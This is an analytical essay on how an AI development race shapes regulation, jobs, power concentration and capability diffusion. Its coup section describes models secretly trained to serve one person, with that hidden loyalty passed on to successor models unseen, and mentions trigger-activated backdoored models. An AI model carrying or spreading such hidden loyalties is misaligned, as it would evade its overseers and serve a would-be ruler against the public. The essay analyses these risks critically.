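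The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But small errors compound, so a 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth in the time horizon over 24 months anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold. Equal multiples of task length also may not be equal steps in difficulty, since *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds a kink in the relation between the two from 2 to 30 minutes.

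Racing is only one cause of the faster pace. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that progress on several measures sped up around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which works best in fields like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, credits this kind of training for the speedup and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

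AI also speeds up AI research. Newsroom America reports that a METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Nobody knows what the doubling time would be if developers hurried only for ordinary commercial reasons and not because they feared one another. If it were five months, horizons would grow 28-fold in 24 months, and racing would account for the difference between 28-fold and 100-fold. Legislators would still have a hard job without racing.

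### Seven years of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to regulate AI across many of its uses. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states reach a political agreement |
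| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk duties |
| December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses in areas such as hiring and policing |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates, which replace August 2026 and August 2027. If the EU keeps to the new timetable, the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, and the last more than seven years after it.

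On the seven-month doubling trend, time horizons grew about 50-fold between the proposal and the Act's entry into force. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The later delay came from step 5, and the Commission attributed it mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to comply. At the 3.6-month doubling pace, time horizons would grow 22-fold during the 16-month postponement alone.

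The Commission also presented the amendment as part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to delay its own rules, so racing may lengthen the last step as well as make the next capability arrive sooner.

Still, a law that takes a long time to pass isn't necessarily out of date when it takes effect. A rule against discriminatory hiring applies no matter how capable the model is. Laws about particular uses of AI will probably stay relevant longer than laws that list dangerous capabilities or the tests for them.

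### Decades of change in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would happen if AI did so much research that a century of technological progress took place in a decade. They worry that research would speed up far more than the institutions that have to deal with its results.

The history of nuclear weapons shows what a tenfold difference in speed would mean. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. If research had moved ten times as fast, getting from the discovery to the test would have taken eight months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first test. If diplomacy had kept its normal speed, those 23 years would have contained 230 years' worth of weapons research.

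MacAskill and Moorhouse include AI takeover among the challenges of such a period, but most of the challenges they list don't depend on misalignment. These include new weapons of mass destruction, ways for a small group to entrench its power or values, claims to resources in space, and the question of what people owe digital minds.

A single developer could also compress a decade of changes into a shorter period if its AI systems became good enough at research. A race makes it harder for that developer to slow those changes down, because a rival would keep developing its own systems.

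### Jobs lost faster than people can find new ones

Suppose AI eliminates 10 million jobs in a country where 1 million displaced workers a year can find comparable new ones. If the losses are spread over fifteen years, about 670,000 people lose their jobs each year, and all of them can find comparable work. If the same losses happen over five years, 2 million people lose their jobs each year, and 5 million are still looking for comparable work at the end. It would take another five years for all of them to find it.

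This assumes that new jobs exist. Amodei thinks there is a decent possibility that AI causes lasting job loss because it broadly replicates human thinking. In that case, slower development would postpone the loss but not prevent it. He also worries that AI may advance too quickly for labour markets to recover as they usually do, and only this second problem can be due to racing.

The evidence so far shows that AI has had a small effect on employment. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in an economy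 with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. Goldman sees the effect mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

Companies' own explanations for layoffs are a poor measure of how many jobs are lost to AI. An employer may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, or cut jobs because of AI without saying so. Counting layoffs also misses jobs that employers never advertise, so it would not show a hiring slowdown that hurts people starting their careers. However, Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. The race presumably created some of those jobs, but many of them will end when construction finishes.

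None of these figures separates the effects of racing from those of AI in general. They do suggest that the labour market has had enough time to adapt so far, at least in the United States.

### Losing influence while every system obeys

Jobs give people political and economic influence as well as income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose that influence even if no AI system rebels, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

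They start from the observation that economies and governments mostly serve people because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Voting and boycotts give people explicit control, but the dependence matters more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. AI could weaken it in this way:

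1. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at a growing share of work, including management decisions.
2. Firms that hand these decisions to AI grow faster than firms that insist on human approval.
3. Income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and consumers have a smaller share of what the economy produces.
4. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
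5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to reverse the earlier steps.

Selection among firms can shrink the share of the economy that people run, even if no firm changes how it operates. Suppose half the economy consists of firms that keep people in charge and grow 2% a year, while the other half delegates to AI and grows 10%. After 20 years, the first group's share has fallen from 50% to 18%. This can happen even if everyone gets richer and every AI system follows its instructions.

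Kulveit and colleagues call this milder outcome relative disempowerment. In the worst case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

The competition in this story is mostly between firms and states that use AI, and it could happen even if one unhurried laboratory had developed the technology. Racing to build better models matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Societies took decades to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies" against spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. They would have to recognise subtler manipulation and rewrite their tax and labour laws while AI was already changing the culture and politics in which they made those decisions. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement.

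The most obvious objection to the argument is that if AI systems obey their owners, those owners still have influence, so power is concentrated in a few people rather than lost by everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour may be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. An owner who follows an AI's advice on every decision, because competitors do the same, may have little real choice. I think this reply works better for owners of competing firms than for someone who has already defeated all competitors and could slow down.

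Obedient AI advisers could also help people see the problem coming and agree on how to stop it, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to accept a competitive disadvantage. The remedies depend on one another. For example, a state might want to protect workers' economic power, but companies that profit from replacing those workers would lobby against it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A technical plateau, a public backlash or a law could interrupt it. Income data also don't yet show the process under way, since Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe labour's share of US income as remarkably stable for over a century. A sustained fall in that share, without new sources of income for households, would be evidence for the theory.

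### Whether slow adoption gives society enough time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish what AI can do from how much people use it. Adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change, which has little to do with the latest model. Factories took roughly forty years to benefit fully from electric power because they first had to reorganise their buildings and their work around it. If AI spreads at a similar speed, a race at the frontier barely shortens the time anyone has to adapt.

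METR's warnings about its own measure, Naam's comparison and the employment figures all support this view. According to METR, some tasks are worth automating only when a system succeeds more than 98% of the time, so a 50% time horizon can get much longer before an employer changes anything. Slow adoption also makes the Collingridge dilemma less severe, because a technology is easier to regulate when few firms depend on it.

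But some capabilities do harm without wide adoption. A criminal group with a model that finds security flaws can attack banks before they reorganise. Amodei says that one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, changed the global cybersecurity landscape by itself. A single ministry that adopts AI surveillance can affect a whole population.

If alignment cost nothing, employers would probably adopt AI faster too. They are cautious partly because they can't trust an AI system to pursue the goal they gave it. If they could, they would still have to worry about mistakes, but they would have one less reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more persuasive about jobs than about security or state power, and their case would be somewhat weaker if alignment cost nothing.

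### Whether AI can speed up institutions as well

Aligned AI could help governments as much as it helps developers. In one afternoon, it could give officials a draft law, a forecast of the law's effects on every industry, and a reply to each of 10,000 public comments. Officials could also trust its advice, which they cannot do while alignment remains unsolved.

The slowest steps limit how much AI can speed up lawmaking. Suppose our 24-month law needs 8 months of research and drafting and 16 months of consultation, bargaining, votes and notice to the people who have to comply. If AI makes the research and drafting instant, the law still takes 16 months. At the 3.6-month pace, time horizons grow 22-fold in that time. That is far less than the 100-fold growth over 24 months, but still twice what legislators faced over 24 months at the old pace. To do better, they would have to shorten the bargaining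 and the notice, which exist partly so that people can object.

METR's tests suggest that AI currently helps research more than regulation. The models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and regulation depends heavily on judgment. Regulators would especially want help designing tests for frontier models, the task on which METR's staff found none of the AI's work useful. AI's help with regulation may catch up quickly, though.

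MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave to an aligned superintelligence. If a problem will arise only after such a system exists, preparing now may be a waste of effort, because the system will do it better. They identify four kinds of exception:

- Some challenges arrive before the system does. Mass unemployment among programmers could be one.
- Some opportunities close early. Rivals may agree to share power only while neither knows who will win.
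- Early decisions set precedents, such as the first rules on who owns what an AI system invents.
- Some preparations take a long time however good the advice is. Building trust between two governments is an example.

A race makes the first two exceptions more common because more happens before anyone has a chance to consult the system. When alignment costs nothing, the rest of the argument for leaving things to AI is stronger than it is today.

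### Lives lost by waiting

The last objection is that giving society more time to adapt would lead to more deaths. Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, many of those who die during a delay would otherwise have lived.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately would kill everyone with probability x, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below about 33%.

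These limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while the danger falls. The best delay in the simplest version is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the danger of a launch today, r is the rate at which that danger declines, m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the risk with it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. When p₀ is zero, any delay only leads to more deaths.

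Bostrom has catastrophes caused by AI in mind, especially misalignment. But the formula works for any danger that waiting would reduce, so we can suppose that alignment is free and let p₀ stand for the danger of launching before society is ready. A great-power war could be part of it. These are the best delays:

| Danger of launching today | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger halves every year |
|---|---|---|
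| 0% | none | none |
| 5% | none | 7 months |
| 10% | none | 19 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

If institutions adapt slowly, no delay is worthwhile unless the danger exceeds about 19%. If they could halve the danger every year, 3.4% would be enough. So the case for waiting depends as much on how well society would use the time as on how dangerous it is to rush.

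These percentages also have to represent deaths. Bostrom notes that p₀ can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so 10% could mean a 20% chance of a war that kills half the world's people. Five million people spending years without comparable work would add almost nothing to p₀. On this measure, most of the harms in this section are too small to justify a delay.

Several of Bostrom's assumptions favour haste, however. He counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Counting them would give far more weight to a permanent loss of political freedom. The benefit may also be smaller than he assumes. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, a 10% danger that halves every year would justify a delay of about three years instead of 19 months. Versions of the model that give less weight to distant years or allow for risk aversion can also favour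 longer waits. Giving priority to the worst-off generally favours shorter ones, because people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least time to wait.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician, finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65. If alignment cost nothing, he would have much less reason for that fear, but the objections about future generations and about what people value besides years of life would remain.

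The medical benefits need working institutions too. Amodei says that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and that AI would overload that process unless governments reformed it. In the simple model, the risk of death falls as soon as superintelligence is launched. But patients would have to wait for new treatments to be approved, so shortening approval by four years could save as many lives as launching superintelligence four years earlier. A race would leave governments less time to make such reforms.

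Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His rough practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He thinks current leads are a few months, so a developer that wanted to give governments 19 months to prepare would need its rivals to wait too.

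## Power concentrated in whoever leads

A lead of a few months would matter much more if its holder could turn it into lasting power. The usual account of how that might happen has five steps:

1. Better AI speeds up AI research.
2. Faster research extends the leader's lead.
3. The lead brings money, hacking ability and military strength.
4. AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
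5. The leader uses its strength to stop anyone else from catching up.

The speedup in research, for which METR found evidence at Anthropic, is the only step that has clearly happened. The gains in money and strength have partly happened. Amodei thinks the best models are already good enough at hacking that they could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure, and armed forces buy frontier models. But a company that sells a model to an army gains revenue, not control of the army's weapons. The other steps are conjecture, since nobody has yet seen automated research widen a lead, a state replace most of its soldiers or officials with AI, or an AI developer shut out its rivals.

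Replacing people with AI would probably do the most to concentrate power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, as an army of obedient drones would have done. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this dependence on human cooperation could weaken without anyone in particular gaining control, but in the case considered here, one ruler or company gains it.

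In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the end point a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority in technology or anything else great enough to achieve "complete world domination". Whether one project gets this far depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the first project to get there would probably be alone. If the change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a change lasting months or a few years could have either result.

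A country with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949, and it did not try to conquer its rivals. It had few bombs for much of that time, so its advantage may never have been decisive.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that AI capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/T) times the runner-up's:

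| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 4 | 11 | 102 |

A race that speeds up progress gives the leader a larger capability advantage from the same lead time. With a six-month lead, the leader has 1.4 times the runner-up's capability at the slowest rate of progress and 3.2 times at the fastest. The two faster rates are METR's old and new estimates of time-horizon growth.

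But racing may also shorten the lead, because the developers behind hurry too. If a race cut the doubling time from 12 months to 3.6 and the lead from 6 months to 1.8, the ratio would stay at 1.4. If it cut the lead to one month, the ratio would fall to 1.2. Racing therefore increases the leader's advantage only when the doubling time shrinks by a larger proportion than the lead does.

A lead in AI capability also does not give a country an equal lead in power, because even well-designed drones take factories and metal to build. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's military strength is its AI capability to the power 0.3 multiplied by its industrial capacity to the power 0.7. If two countries had equal industrial capacity and one had AI 3.2 times as capable, it would be only 1.4 times as strong, and its rival could match it with about 65% more industrial capacity.

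A small advantage could be decisive in some tasks. If one side's AI can break into the other's military networks, and the other side's AI can neither keep it out nor break in itself, it hardly matters how much more capable the first AI is. A leader with a modest lead would need to find such a threshold, and it probably couldn't know in advance where one lay.

### How close the leading labs are

Leads in AI do not seem to grow by themselves, since no developer is pulling away from the others. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Google's best model in that ranking had 50, but its Gemini 4 Carbon later passed both with 60.

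By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, putting Anthropic back in the lead, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 for Anthropic's model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, which was 5 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's lead of about 3 points was smaller than that gain.

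The ranking also depends on who does the testing. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using 206 tasks from fields they consider especially valuable for frontier AI, such as chip design, biology and finance.

Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are months behind rather than years. On October 27 the best such model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese company that had not yet released the weights. It scored 46 points on the Artificial Analysis index, 12 fewer than the leader. The gap was 3 points on the previous version of the index, so its size depends a good deal on the choice of tests. The new version relies mostly on tests whose questions or answers are kept private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare models for them.

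These rankings are evidence against a winner-takes-all race. AI has been speeding up research at the leading companies, yet none has gained a lasting lead. This may be partly because they all do research with AI of about the same quality. Techniques also spread when researchers publish or change employers.

However, rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. A developer that had begun to pull ahead of its competitors might keep its best model for its own research, and its public models would look no better than theirs.

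### Whether automated research could break the tie

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose that Lab A's first doubling of capability takes 8 months, and that each new system is so much better at research that the next doubling takes half as long. Lab B goes through exactly the same stages two months later:

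| Months since Lab A started | Lab A's doublings | Lab B's doublings | Lab A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.2 times |
| 12 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 times |
| 14 | 3 | 2 | 2 times |
| 15 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 times |
| 15.5 | 5 | 2.75 | 4.8 times |

Lab A's advantage grows from 1.2 times to 4.8 times in seven and a half months, even though Lab B is never more than two months behind. The close rankings of 2026 are consistent with this, because two labs at an early stage would look nearly level.

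Doublings can't keep getting faster forever. Research needs experiments, and experiments need chips that even a brilliant AI cannot produce in a week. If progress stopped after five doublings, Lab B would catch up two months later. To stay ahead, Lab A would have to use those two months to do something Lab B could not undo. It couldn't build an army in that time, but it might be able to sabotage Lab B's data centres or persuade a government to shut Lab B down.

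The prediction that automated research will break the tie therefore assumes that research will keep accelerating for long enough, and that the leader will be willing and able to use a short window aggressively. METR's estimates suggest that progress has sped up, but nothing so far supports the second assumption.

### Coups with obedient AI

Someone could also seize power within a single country, which requires much less than dominating the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group might do this.

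A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey only the head of state. This would remove the people who might refuse an illegal order, leak it or go on strike. The regime could then do without even its own supporters, so it might last longer than any earlier dictatorship.

The head of an AI company, or a spy inside it, could train a system to secretly serve one person. If AI does the company's research, that system can pass the loyalty on to the next model without any human employee knowing. Years later, an army could be using drones loyal to somebody outside the chain of command. Researchers have already trained models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears, though hiding a loyalty from determined inspectors for years would be much harder.

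A few people could keep the most capable AI systems for themselves. They might have millions of expert AI hackers, weapons designers and political strategists when nobody else had any. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as other forces did not intervene.

None of these routes requires misalignment. They differ in what rules built into the models could prevent:

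| Route | Whose wishes the AI follows | What built-in rules could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one person | The ruler's | Make systems refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them |
| Hidden loyalty | The insider's, against its users | Make research systems refuse to train hidden loyalties into new models |
| Exclusive access | The few people who have it | Make systems refuse to help plan a coup, even for their developer |

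Strictly speaking, the assumption that alignment costs nothing rules out AI systems with hidden loyalties, but someone plotting to seize power has an obvious reason to build one anyway. Easy, reliable alignment would also make a hidden loyalty more dependable.

Built-in rules would let AI systems refuse orders, much as the troops could in 1991. But these rules would be a form of value alignment, so whoever controls training could still remove them. To guard against that, Davidson and colleagues recommend inspecting models for hidden loyalties, disclosing how companies use their computing power, and giving several independent groups access to the best systems. Even with these safeguards, a ruler could entrench power by legal means, and a system that followed the law would help the ruler do it.

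Amodei worries about the same dangers and proposes putting some of the safeguards into law. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and a judge or a legal panel might control an off switch. Governments could not use such weapons on their own people. Anyone the government sued or regulated would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

Amodei also worries about companies. The East India Company, for example, came to rule much of India with a private army. He doubts it is safe to leave very capable AI entirely to governments or entirely to companies. Anthropic has an independent trust to hold it to its mission, but Amodei wants the industry to find mechanisms that go further.

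*Alignment is not enough* argues that if a company builds an AGI that does exactly what the company intends, a body with more democratic legitimacy should take control of it. This could be an international council whose members each hold part of a secret key, so that they can use the system only when they all agree. They might agree on cancer research but probably not on weapons. Without such a handover, even well-meaning leaders of the company might go too far. They could begin by developing vaccines, then pressure officials to distribute them, and eventually decide elections in order to fix the health system.

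Creating this council could take years, and a rival might be only a few months behind Onus. The essay lists a lead of at least several years among the things that would make the problem less urgent. A short lead makes it harder for Onus to dominate everyone, but it also leaves less time to arrange legitimate control. This loss of time is the clearest harm that racing adds. A single developer that wasn't racing could still attempt any of these coups, but it would have less excuse for secrecy, and legislators would have more time to write the rules. Racing armies may also adopt autonomous weapons before anyone has tested whom the weapons obey.

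### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who may decide what an obedient AI system does. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove every restriction on the department's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

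These limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. It wanted to keep them partly because it believed Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and might collect more data about Americans than its user intended. It also wanted to keep them because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. If alignment cost nothing, much of the worry about reliability would disappear, but the worry about surveillance would grow because the system would be better at it.

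Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. He called their concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days to provide Claude without the restrictions, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company.

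The strongest argument for the government is that an unelected private company should not decide how an elected government's armed forces use a legal tool. Amodei had publicly agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. The argument for Anthropic is that laws written before AI may permit surveillance that legislators never considered. Government agencies can already buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk, and Amodei wants Congress to stop them. A new law would address the government's objection better than a contract would, but the race leaves less time to pass one.

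Two courts have ruled on whether the government could punish Anthropic, and they disagree:

- On August 27 the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. It also found that Hegseth had misused one of the supply-chain laws. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.
- On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement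 of restrictions".

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals ruling stands alongside the Californian one.

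If the appeals court's reasoning survives, it will be harder to rely on built-in rules to prevent coups. To a commander, a model that refuses some orders is less reliable than one that refuses none. A government could exclude models that refuse orders for that reason, without planning anything illegal. Nothing in the remaining models would then stop a later government that did plan something illegal.

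### Whether competition disperses power

The Pentagon's choice of vendors is also relevant to an argument for racing. If only one developer has frontier AI, everyone depends on the good intentions of its leaders. If five developers have systems of similar quality, a would-be ruler faces opponents with comparable AI. Customers can switch, employees can leave, and a regulator can use one company's model to inspect another's for hidden loyalties. Free alignment strengthens this argument by removing a major drawback of having many developers, the risk that any of them might build a misaligned system.

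The rankings suggest that competition has dispersed power among developers so far, but it also increases the number of people who could try to seize power. Suppose that each developer's leaders have a 2% chance of trying and that a monopolist's attempt would succeed. With one developer, the chance of a seizure is 2%. With five, the chance that somebody tries is about 10%, so competition reduces the danger only if rivals would stop roughly four attempts in five. They might well do so when their systems are nearly equal, but would be less likely to if automated research had put one developer far ahead.

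Power spread among companies may still be concentrated relative to everyone else. Five companies could share control of an economy in which nobody else has much influence. A government with authority over all five has no rival among them, and if one refuses a request, it can turn to another that is more compliant. That is roughly what Hegseth told Anthropic. Competition kept the Pentagon from depending on a single company, but it also weakened Anthropic's ability to refuse.

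The argument also doesn't show that haste is useful. Power is dispersed because several developers are at about the same level, and they could stay level while all moving more slowly. Merging them into one project would end the race but also the dispersal, so it is a poor way to slow down if concentrated power is the main worry.

### Whether democracies have to lead

Another argument for racing accepts that AI may concentrate power and concludes that democracies must therefore have it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and Amodei makes a version of it. At its strongest, it goes like this:

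1. Very capable AI will be the main source of military and economic power.
2. Somebody will build it, whatever democracies do.
3. Past dictatorships ended because soldiers mutinied, citizens rebelled or rulers died without a loyal successor. AI police, soldiers and surveillance could prevent the first two and help a regime to survive the third.
4. Democracies have courts, elections and a free press, which can correct a bad government.
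5. So it is far better for democracies to lead, even if hurrying has costs.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes AI systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In the June essay, Amodei writes that a country facing such AI with none of its own, or with AI only three years behind, could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

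This argument is stronger if alignment costs nothing, because a dictator would no longer have to fear losing control of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down for safety when it mattered. Most of that benefit would disappear in this case, although a leader could still use the time to write laws.

The comparison with swordsmen depends on a very long lead. At METR's recent rate, a three-year lead is ten doublings, or a ratio of about 1,000, while a six-month lead gives a ratio of only 3.2. The leading Chinese developers are months behind, so today's gap is far too small for the comparison, and it might never be large enough if they keep up their pace.

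A dictator also doesn't need to lead the world in AI to become impossible to remove. The regime's systems only have to be better than those its citizens can use, and it can block their access to anything better. A government six months behind the frontier could entrench itself this way six months later than one at the frontier. Winning the race would help democracies protect themselves and their allies from conquest. But it would free people already living under a dictator only if the winner used its advantage to change their government, which is close to the world domination in Bostrom's definition.

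The leading democracy also might not stay democratic. Amodei acknowledges this danger and wants every member of a coalition of democracies to adopt safeguards against repression by AI. In the Anthropic dispute, a district court was able to rule that the government had illegally punished a critic and to order a remedy, which courts in a dictatorship rarely can. But the ruling came exactly six months after Trump's order, and AI time horizons more than triple in six months at the recent rate measured by METR. Courts working at their normal speed may be too slow to stop someone using AI to seize power.

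Finally, a case for leading can be made without a case for hurrying. Amodei's main proposal is that democracies share advanced chips and the machines that make them while denying both to adversaries. If this lengthened the democracies' lead from six months to twelve and the doubling time stayed at seven months, their advantage would grow from 1.8 times to 3.3 times without anyone there working faster. They could use part of the longer lead to write rules against coups. But the rival would see an attempt to keep it permanently weaker, and fear of domination is a familiar reason for war.

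## Faster spread of dangerous capabilities

When a capability spreads quickly, no one can use it to dominate the world, but criminals and terrorists get it too, and an obedient system is more useful to them than a misaligned one. Suppose a gang sends AI agents to break into a bank. The plan has 32 steps, and any error ruins it. If the agents misread their instructions on 5% of steps, the plan works 19% of the time. If better alignment cuts the error rate to 1%, the plan works 72% of the time.

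Value alignment could stop a gang from misusing AI if the gang had to use a system that someone else controlled. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, a capable model running on local hardware would be an ideal assistant for a group seeking a weapon of mass destruction, because nobody could detect the misuse or enforce the model's safeguards. An AI race affects who can get such a model and how soon.

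### Spread that would happen without a race

AI gets cheaper to reproduce whether or not anyone is racing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to improvements in chips, which deliver more computing power per dollar, and in algorithms, which need less of it. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

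In the figures they cite, computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computing power needed for image classification halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of training about every six and a half months. If frontier models followed the same pattern, reproducing a $100 million model would cost about $8 million after two years and $600,000 after four. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell at close to this pace. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

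As training gets cheaper, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Large developers therefore reach a new capability first, followed by mid-sized companies and then individuals. By the time individuals have it, large developers have something better, which may be useful for defence.

This order does not always hold. If a model is already about as good at a task as it can usefully be, the leader stops pulling ahead and everyone else catches up. Some specialised tools also need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much as GPT-3, so a regulator who watched only the biggest developers could miss some biological tools.

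A race makes dangerous capabilities appear and spread sooner because developers spend more on chips and algorithms. But it can slow the spread by making developers more secretive. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no details of GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growing secrecy of frontier developers to both competition and fear of misuse.

### Routes that racing opens or shortens

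Rivals close behind the leader soon match its capabilities, including dangerous ones, and each rival is another company that has to keep criminals from using its systems. A profitable market would attract followers even without a race, but fear of being left behind makes them catch up faster.

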